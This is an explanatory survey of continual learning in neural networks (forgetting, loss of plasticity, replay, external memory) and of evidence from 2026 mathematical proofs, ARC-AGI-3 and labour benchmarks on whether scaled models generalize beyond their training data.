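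Simply continuing gradient training can fail in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, updates for new data overwrite weights that old skills depend on. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new.

### How new training overwrites old skills

A network with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at 0, and two tasks share w₁:

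- task A: inputs (1, 0), target 2
- task B: inputs (1, 1), target 0

Training on task A raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 0, because the second input is 0. The output for task B is then 2 when it should be 0. Task B's inputs are both 1, so training on it lowers both weights equally, until they reach 1 and −1. The network now gets task B right, but its output for task A has dropped from 2 to 1.

Weights of 2 and −2 solve both tasks, so the network did not have to forget task A. Gradient descent converges to these weights if training alternates between the tasks. Another round of A and then B gives 1.5 and −1.5, the next gives 1.75 and −1.75, and the error on task A halves each time. The gradient for task B was correct, but it reflected only the loss on task B.

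If the network had only the weight w₁, alternating between the tasks would not help. Task A needs a weight of 2 and task B needs 0, so training on both would settle around 1, which is wrong for both. Forgetting can therefore come from the order of the training data or from having too few weights.

### Losing the ability to learn

The main evidence on plasticity comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote. The researchers turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. In each one, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 small images, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

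On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates they did worse.

In another test, an 18-layer residual network learned five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it beat networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs. Forgetting could not explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old classes. The decline was much worse in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

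Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the networks had gone dormant, the weights had grown, and the remaining units had become more alike. Dormancy tends to last because gradient descent cannot change the weights of a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input. Some standard techniques, including the Adam optimizer and normalization, made the loss of plasticity worse.

### Continual backpropagation

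Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps the ordinary backward pass and adds a small random step. After each update, the program does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to the age of each unit.
2. It updates a running score of how useful each unit is, where h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights: new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|
3. It considers only units above a minimum age, and now and then selects the one with the lowest score. In a layer of 512 units, this happened about once every 200 updates.
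4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
5. It resets the unit's score and age to zero, so the unit has time to become useful before it can be replaced again.

Suppose three units have outputs of 2, 0.01 and 1, and the absolute values of their outgoing weights sum to 1.5, 2 and 0.3. The products are 3, 0.02 and 0.3, so the algorithm replaces the second unit, even though it has the largest outgoing weights. The new unit does not affect the network's output at first because its outgoing weights start at zero. It can still learn because the gradient for those weights depends on the unit's output, which is usually nonzero given its new incoming weights. Once the outgoing weights have changed, the error signal reaches the incoming weights too.

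Continual backpropagation gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test. Combined with weight decay, it also kept the robot improving.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component, but their own results are less clear-cut. On the ImageNet tasks, weight decay alone, which involves no randomness, let a network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In the 100-class test, however, the network that fell behind was already using weight decay.

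They also state that the problem "is not intrinsic to deep learning", and *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) supports this. It reports that deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLU or similar function between them, do not lose plasticity. These networks can't replace ordinary ones because they can represent only linear functions. But they are also trained by gradient descent, which suggests that the loss of plasticity comes from combining gradients with nonlinear units.

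### Plasticity in language models

Researchers have since used continual backpropagation in other work, including *Class-Incremental Learning for Honey Botanical Origin Classification with Hyperspectral Images* (2025), but it seems no one has published a test of it on a large language model. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measure how serious plasticity loss is and list continual backpropagation as a possible remedy, but they don't test it.

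They trained eight transformers, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each before moving to the next. After each full cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the larger ones held out longer. If P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, the decline began after about this many blocks of 5 billion tokens:

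T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Ten times as many parameters therefore delay the decline by a factor of 6.7. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to a 2025 finding by Jacob Springer and colleagues that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 45 trillion tokens, more than the 33 trillion the model trained on. That is a very long extrapolation from models with at most 314 million parameters. The effect was also small. The largest of these smaller models had become more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it began to get worse.

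Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not find a single cause that explained every case. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant. A model with 12 million parameters lost more plasticity, but its share of dormant units stopped rising early. Continual backpropagation replaces little-used units, so it may not be enough to preserve plasticity in language models.

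### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old data with the new, much like alternating between tasks A and B. Outside developers often lack a model's original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a frozen copy of the model write text before the new training began. They then penalized the model for changing its predictions on that text:

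total loss = loss on new data + λ × change in predictions on replayed text

A small model was taught four simple skills in sequence, including adding numbers and sorting digits. It kept the earlier skills when training included replay and completely lost them otherwise. Replay also worked on the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which learned Verilog, a chip design language, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

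Replay cannot give a full network more capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, after which it could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per parameter had enough capacity for both languages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, counting all 1.6 trillion parameters, so it may have plenty of capacity left. But nobody has shown that the same limits apply at that size.

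*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports that an approximate form of replay reduced forgetting about threefold, and more than sevenfold when combined with a penalty on changes to the model. Neither version made the model worse at learning the new task. Developers already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training the open model Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included some of its original training data and text it had generated.

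*RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from another source. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) traced the difference to the fact that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers.

For example, a model might answer a question wrongly 80% of the time, correctly in its usual wording 19%, and correctly in an unusual wording 1%. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the usual wording, because the model produces it 19 times as often as the unusual one. Supervised training on the unusual wording has to shift nearly all the probability to it, which disturbs more of what the model had learned.

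*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to replay. The model answers old questions again, and only its successful answers go back into training. Replaying its poor answers worked less well than replaying the stored originals, so the quality of the answers matters too.

Reinforcement learning does not fully prevent forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows models losing solutions they had found earlier in the same run. Replaying successful attempts had mixed effects, from a gain of 10.6 percentage points on one measure to a loss of 3.4 on another.

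### Periodic retraining

Training a new network from scratch on old and new data together avoids both failures. Dohare and colleagues called this the most common way to absorb large amounts of new data, though it can cost millions of dollars each time. Developers can also update an existing model. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), they do this centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

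Updating a trained model could take much less computation than retraining it. If DeepSeek had a trillion tokens of new text, retraining V4-Pro from scratch would take 34 trillion tokens. Continuing from the existing weights, with a trillion replayed tokens mixed in, would take 2 trillion, or about 6% as much computation. This is worthwhile only if the updated model is about as good as a retrained one, and in the 100-class image test the updated network was worse than the retrained one.

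### Memory outside the weights

An AI agent can also store its experience as text, without changing its weights, and use that text through in-context learning. The context window limits how much it can use at once. A million tokens would hold about 25 days of what a person hears and reads, at 30,000 words a day. Many agents therefore write notes or search a store of past events.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested how much this helps in six fields. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, so what it works out early on should save effort later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated:

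gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
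| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

No system achieved much more than a quarter of the possible improvement. Keeping the full history usually worked better than using special memory systems, although Mem0 did equally well with GPT-5.4. Agents often held on to early conclusions even after feedback showed those conclusions were wrong.

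Memory also helps newer models, but mainly by making them faster. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on series of related machine learning problems, usually with a 30-minute limit for each. One version of each agent kept its files and history from problem to problem, while the other started each problem from scratch. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with memory led by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points on average, and only two of the five were still ahead. Memory had saved them from rediscovering things that the agents without it could work out before the deadline.

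*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer professional assignments, in which later stages build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the stages with its weights frozen and its memory kept. This score is weak evidence about learning itself, because the main results do not compare systems with and without memory. A failed stage also ends the assignment, and all later stages count as failures.

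### Parts that learn at different speeds

A third approach is to let some weights change during use. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) compare current language models to patients with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. A transformer's attention responds to every new token, but its weights stay fixed during use. The team proposes updating some weights at a range of speeds between these extremes.

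In their design, a chain of blocks replaces the part of each layer that stores most long-term knowledge. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 2,000. At each update, a block takes a gradient step based on the tokens since its last one. A fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. A slower block may still hold that information and can pass some of it back, because training links the fast block's starting weights to the slow one.

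Behrouz and colleagues added such blocks to Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost most of the gains it had shown when each language was learned separately. A version with three extra levels of memory kept nearly all of those gains.

The researchers also trained smaller models from scratch and tested whether the models could find facts hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. Hope-Attention is a transformer with the new blocks. Hope uses the same blocks but replaces attention with a component that modifies its own weights.

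| What the model had to find | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| A number | 94.2% | 94.4% | 78.2% |
| A long identifier | 40.8% | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| One item among many similar ones | 61.4% | 60.8% | 14.8% |
| Answers to several queries | 29.8% | 30.6% | 14.2% |
| Several values for one item | 21.5% | 24.8% | 11.4% |

The new blocks helped a lot with passkeys but made little difference elsewhere, and replacing attention made most results worse. These tests also cover memory only within a single text. The translation result is more relevant to continual learning, but it covers only two languages, which is far less than months of varied work.

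### Where the fault lies

The evidence so far does not suggest a basic defect in gradient training. In the two-weight example, the same gradients caused forgetting or prevented it, depending on the order of the data. Replay works for the same reason in models of up to a billion parameters, and deep linear networks remain able to learn under gradient descent. The case for a defect would be much stronger if large networks with spare capacity still lost the ability to learn despite replay, weight decay and random resets, while networks of the same size trained without gradients did not.

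If the problem is mainly one of scheduling, developers should be able to update one large model every week for years. A model that stayed as good as one retrained from scratch on all the same data, at a fraction of the cost, would settle the question. Most of the evidence favours the scheduling explanation, but it comes from small models and short sequences of tasks. Loss of plasticity could still appear later, and a fix might need a small random step like the one in continual backpropagation. Nearly all the learning would still come from gradients, so this would hardly count against the weak claim that general AI will be a network trained by gradients.

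Memory outside the weights is already useful, but it has not yet replaced learning in them. Notes can record a fact or a procedure, but it is less clear that they can produce a skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether a weld will hold. One test would be to give two copies of a model the same year of experience, with one keeping notes and the other updating its weights. If the copy with notes did as well on new tasks, learning in the weights after release would be unnecessary. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues made this comparison, because neither group tested a system that updates its weights.

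## Whether scaled-up models go beyond their training data

A model whose weights stay fixed after release has to handle everything new with what it learned in training. Many sceptics expect it to do this badly because they think gradient training produces networks that interpolate among their examples. They expect a larger model to cover more of what people have already written but not to go beyond it.

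### What the sceptics predict

To interpolate, in the literal sense, is to find a value between known ones. A network that has learned to answer 4 for 2 and 8 for 4 interpolates when it answers 6 for 3. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that networks rarely do this with complex data. If a network has trained on 1,000 examples, the chance that a new example's value for any one feature lies between the lowest and highest values in training is 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 features. If they varied independently, the chance that all of them fell within their training ranges would be only about 0.2%. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, but the researchers found that new images in real collections also almost never lie between the training images.

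The sceptical view is therefore easier to test as a set of predictions about behaviour:

- *New problems.* A model will solve a problem only if its training text contains solutions to very similar ones.
- *Long plans.* Small errors will accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing corrects mistakes, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a plan of 100 steps works 37% of the time, and a plan of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.
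- *Unfamiliar rules.* A model will fail when it has to work out rules that it has not met before.

These predictions looked reasonable until recently. In late 2025 sceptics were still asking why models that had read most of published science had not produced one new and correct idea. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a geometry problem of Paul Erdős by finding a counterexample, using mathematics that was already known. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested then that such results might stay rare. By September, Gasarch (2026) conceded in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that this guess "did not age well".

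### Fluids that reach infinite speed

An open problem has no solution in the training text, which makes mathematics a demanding test of the first prediction. One of the best-known open problems concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity (internal friction) ν, under an outside force f, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

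The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The question was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth the motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite.

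It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and use the equation to calculate the force it needs. Keeping that force smooth is hard, because the other terms all become enormous and have to cancel almost exactly. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close by combining infinitely many well-behaved flows into a "cascade" that has a singularity. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, but the combined force was rough. OpenAI's agents found a singularity with a smooth force, a decisive step that was not in the published literature, although the general strategy was.

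OpenAI's staff guided the search at several points. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a singularity. About 100 agents first solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas from group to group. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine reports an estimated computing cost of several million dollars.

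There is some doubt about what the model had trained on. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also notes that the two teams proved different results about the Euler equations. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, and Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude.

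### An algorithm that the textbooks ruled out

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three variables, such as "a or b or not c". Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The best earlier algorithms took about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n). The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that no algorithm could lower the 0.39 below some constant c greater than zero, so every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps.

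In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released algorithms that break this limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's. Leaving out constants and a much smaller factor, it is:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The multiplier of n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no constant c can hold. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 2¹⁶ variables, 0.31 for 2^1,024 and 0.06 for 2^65,536. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result also gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

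*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. The algorithm is useless in practice, but it is strong evidence against the view that models only interpolate their training data. It contradicts the exponential time hypothesis, which many papers and textbooks assumed in order to prove that other problems are hard. A model that merely reproduced the balance of its training text would have treated the hypothesis as true. Researchers elsewhere published simpler proofs within days, which suggests that the ideas needed were close to known methods, though nobody had combined them.

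### Determinants and permanents

The statement VP ≠ VNP is about two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, each is a sum of the same n! products, except that half of the determinant's products have a minus sign. The determinant can be computed quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed that the permanent cannot, however the additions and multiplications are arranged.

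Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day in November 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's proof, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^((log n)^(4/3)), apart from a constant in the exponent. A little rearranging shows why this is enough:

2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

A fast method would need at most some fixed power of n operations, such as n² or n³. Here the power grows slowly and eventually passes any fixed number. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), four decades of work had produced no lower bound for the permanent beyond about n² × log n. The two companies' proofs appeared less than four hours apart and used different methods.

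The VP ≠ VNP result counters the suspicion that AI succeeds only by finding examples. A search might have found the vortex or the 3-SAT algorithm, but VP ≠ VNP means that no circuits of a certain kind exist, which can't be established by trying out circuits. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that the Claude model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the computer-checkable version, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

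### How much was search and checking

Large-scale search can make a weak solver look strong. If a single attempt has one chance in 1,000 of success, it will nearly always fail, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 = more than 99.99%

This helps only if there is a way to separate the few correct attempts from the thousands of wrong ones. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can do this, because it accepts an argument only if every step follows. People then need to confirm only that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound.

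The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million each. They also exchanged 2.7 million messages, so they were collaborating rather than just guessing independently. Claude needed 14 million tokens for 3-SAT, about as many as one of those agents wrote. The comparison is loose, since the models and problems differ, but it shows that a major result does not always take a huge search. Lean confirmed the Navier–Stokes proof but did not help find it. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean.

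The successes are also selected from a larger number of attempts. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that this was under 10% of the problems its system had tried. Some problems were solved soon after a failed attempt. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero, and had only raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof came about three months later.

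A sceptic can reply that all these proofs recombine known methods. Gasarch answers that about 99% of all theorems probably do. If recombination counts as interpolation, then most human mathematicians interpolate too, and interpolating no longer shows that machines are limited. Lance Fortnow, who runs the Computational Complexity blog with Gasarch, thought in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In the blog's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine it finding the proofs itself. He still believes, more narrowly, that the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) likewise told readers in December not to expect AI to settle the problem soon, a prediction that a proof could refute.

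Other critics, such as De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give humans insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. Human experts have unpacked at least one of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The objection is about the proofs' value to mathematicians. A model that proves an open conjecture has gone beyond its training data even if people learn little from the proof.

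### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests address the prediction about unfamiliar rules. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, and that at least two untrained testers solved each puzzle in the second. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, replaced the grids with small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

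ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly scores on the third version rose:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
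| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

A model could in principle solve such games by trying everything, so the designers also counted actions. They tested about 500 members of the public and expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs, such as a maze solver for a game with guards. This looks a lot like Chollet's proposal, in which a network guides a search for short programs.

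The best models therefore cope with unfamiliar rules, at least in games with fixed mechanics and a definite goal. ARC Prize itself says the test does not capture the open-endedness of the real world. Developers may also have trained on similar games, since some of them are public. Inkling 2 Small's result gives the sceptics some support. It solved over 80% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost none of the games, so a gradient-trained model can become good at one kind of unfamiliar rule without carrying the skill over to another.

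### Freelance projects and research tasks

Ordinary work is a harder test of long-term planning. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as design and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

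The argument that errors accumulate helps to explain both the early failures and the rapid rise in success rates. If a typical project took 20 independent steps with no chance to correct mistakes, a success rate of 2.5% would correspond to 83% reliability per step, and 41.3% to about 96%. Fairly small gains in reliability can thus turn near-total failure into frequent success. Models can also check their work and fix mistakes, which this calculation leaves out. Long tasks are harder, as the sceptics said, but they were wrong to conclude that this sets a fixed limit.

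In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores only about 21% on the same index, though it solved the ARC-AGI-3 games almost perfectly and learned them in fewer moves than people do. A client's instructions are often vague, and there is no on-screen score to show that the work is good enough.

OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own laboratory. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents in October completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An interpolating system would produce this pattern if one task resembled its training examples more than the other. So would a system that generalizes well but has had less practice with some tools or cannot easily test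 its work. The percentages alone do not distinguish these explanations, but they do rule out the assumption that a model that can prove famous theorems must find everyday engineering easy.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

A learner can go far beyond its examples and still need an enormous number of them. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by age 13, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on very roughly 250,000 times as many.

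Most of the bytes a child sees are repetitive, so counting them, as LeCun does, makes the gap between children's data and models' data look smaller than it is. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that attempts to measure the content of an image usually find it equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At 256 tokens an image and one completely new image every second, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours would supply about 15 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of what DeepSeek's model was trained on. Gwern also doubts that children learn faster because they choose what to learn, since many watch the same video hundreds of times.

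The puzzle is deeper because networks often do well in direct comparisons on small amounts of data:

- In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. The best model's translations into English scored 44.7 on a standard scale. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6.
- Lalit Pandey and colleagues compared newborn chicks, which they had raised in chambers with a single object to look at, with transformers that trained on simulated views from the same chambers. Both learned to recognize the object from new angles.
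- Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network in 2024 on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. It then picked the right picture out of four for 62% of the test items, where guessing would give 25%.
- For the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, teams trained language models on at most 100 million words. The best entries beat models trained on trillions of words on the contest's combined score, in which tests of grammar counted for a lot.

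A model can learn much of grammar from about as much text as a child encounters, but nobody has trained a model on that amount that knows or reasons as much as a 13-year-old. The Kalamang models and GPT-6 Astra learned efficiently in use, and Astra needed only a few moves to learn its games, but they had already been trained on a large part of the web, which is far more text than a child encounters.

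*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford, tested how much a developer can get from a fixed amount of text, in this case 200 million tokens, if computation is unlimited. Repeating the text many times and using ever larger models eventually made the results worse. With weight decay raised to about 30 times its usual strength, larger models kept improving. Combining the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The researchers estimated that the best combination of these methods needed 5.2 times less data than their baseline to reach the same loss. That is a large gain for changes to an existing recipe, but far smaller than a factor of 250,000.

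### Gwern's proposal

Gwern suggests a more drastic change. The brain has many more connections than a language model and far less experience, so perhaps developers should imitate it by training much larger networks on small, varied datasets with much higher learning rates.

A one-weight example shows what a high learning rate does. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is about ½ × c × w², where w is the distance from the lowest point and c measures how steeply the sides curve. The gradient is c × w, so with a learning rate η, one step gives:

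new w = (1 − η × c) × old w

If η × c is less than 2, the distance shrinks and training settles in the valley. If it is more than 2, each step lands farther up the opposite side until the weight is thrown out of the valley, which is the "catapulting" in Gwern's title. With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where c is below 20. A high learning rate therefore prevents training from settling in narrow valleys but not in wide ones. The hope is that narrow valleys correspond to memorized answers and wide ones to general rules, as they did in some of the small networks that grokked arithmetic.

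If the proposal is right, such a network would perform badly for most of its training, remember few individual facts and then generalize far better than present models. Gwern compares this with people, who forget their early childhood. The proposed test is to train models with several trillion weights for relatively few steps, then try them on arithmetic and on images altered to fool a network. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely". Kim and colleagues' results fit half of the idea, since larger networks made better use of scarce data once they were regularized with weight decay, but the experiment did not test very high learning rates. The link between wide valleys and good generalization is also disputed, because rescaling the weights of two neighbouring ReLU layers in opposite directions can make a valley narrower without changing the network's output.

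### What evolution supplied

Defenders of scaling reply here, as they do to Sutskever, that pretraining has to supply what humans get from evolution as well as from childhood. On that view, a fair comparison would count the experience of all a child's ancestors along with the child's own.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for vision and movement, but everything children inherit from evolution has to fit in the genome, which is about 130,000 times smaller than DeepSeek's training text. As in Marblestone's account, the genome has room for rules about learning but not for much knowledge. Evolution's role is therefore closer to that of the engineers who choose architectures, objectives and optimizers than to pretraining. This brings the reply close to the sceptics' own point, since it attributes children's speed to an inherited, better way of learning.

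None of this shows that gradients are the obstacle. If evolution mostly found a better architecture and better objectives, gradient training could use those too. Data efficiency matters most for skills that leave few records, such as therapy or private negotiation.

### Where the progress came from

Since 2023, developers have scaled up pretraining, added reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer before answering, improved the algorithms and built better software around the models. Few measurements separate the effects of these changes. Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress of open models came without any fall in pretraining loss, but does not break that half down by cause.

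The contribution of better algorithms depends on scale, so it is hard to state as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they measured the effect of removing improvements from small models, they could account for less than a factor of ten. Most of the rest came from the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows with computation. A large share of the algorithmic progress would therefore not have appeared if companies had kept their models small.

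ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra keep the weights the same and separate the effects of two other factors, reasoning effort and software. The standard software lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
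| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from no reasoning with the standard software to maximum reasoning with OpenAI's software raises the score by 63.4 points. If the reasoning is increased first, it adds 27.5 points, and switching software adds 35.9, or 57% of the gain. If the software is switched first, it adds 61.5 points, or 97% of the gain, and the extra reasoning adds only 1.9. Neither percentage is more correct. The same problem affects any claim that a certain percentage of AI progress came from one cause when the causes interact.

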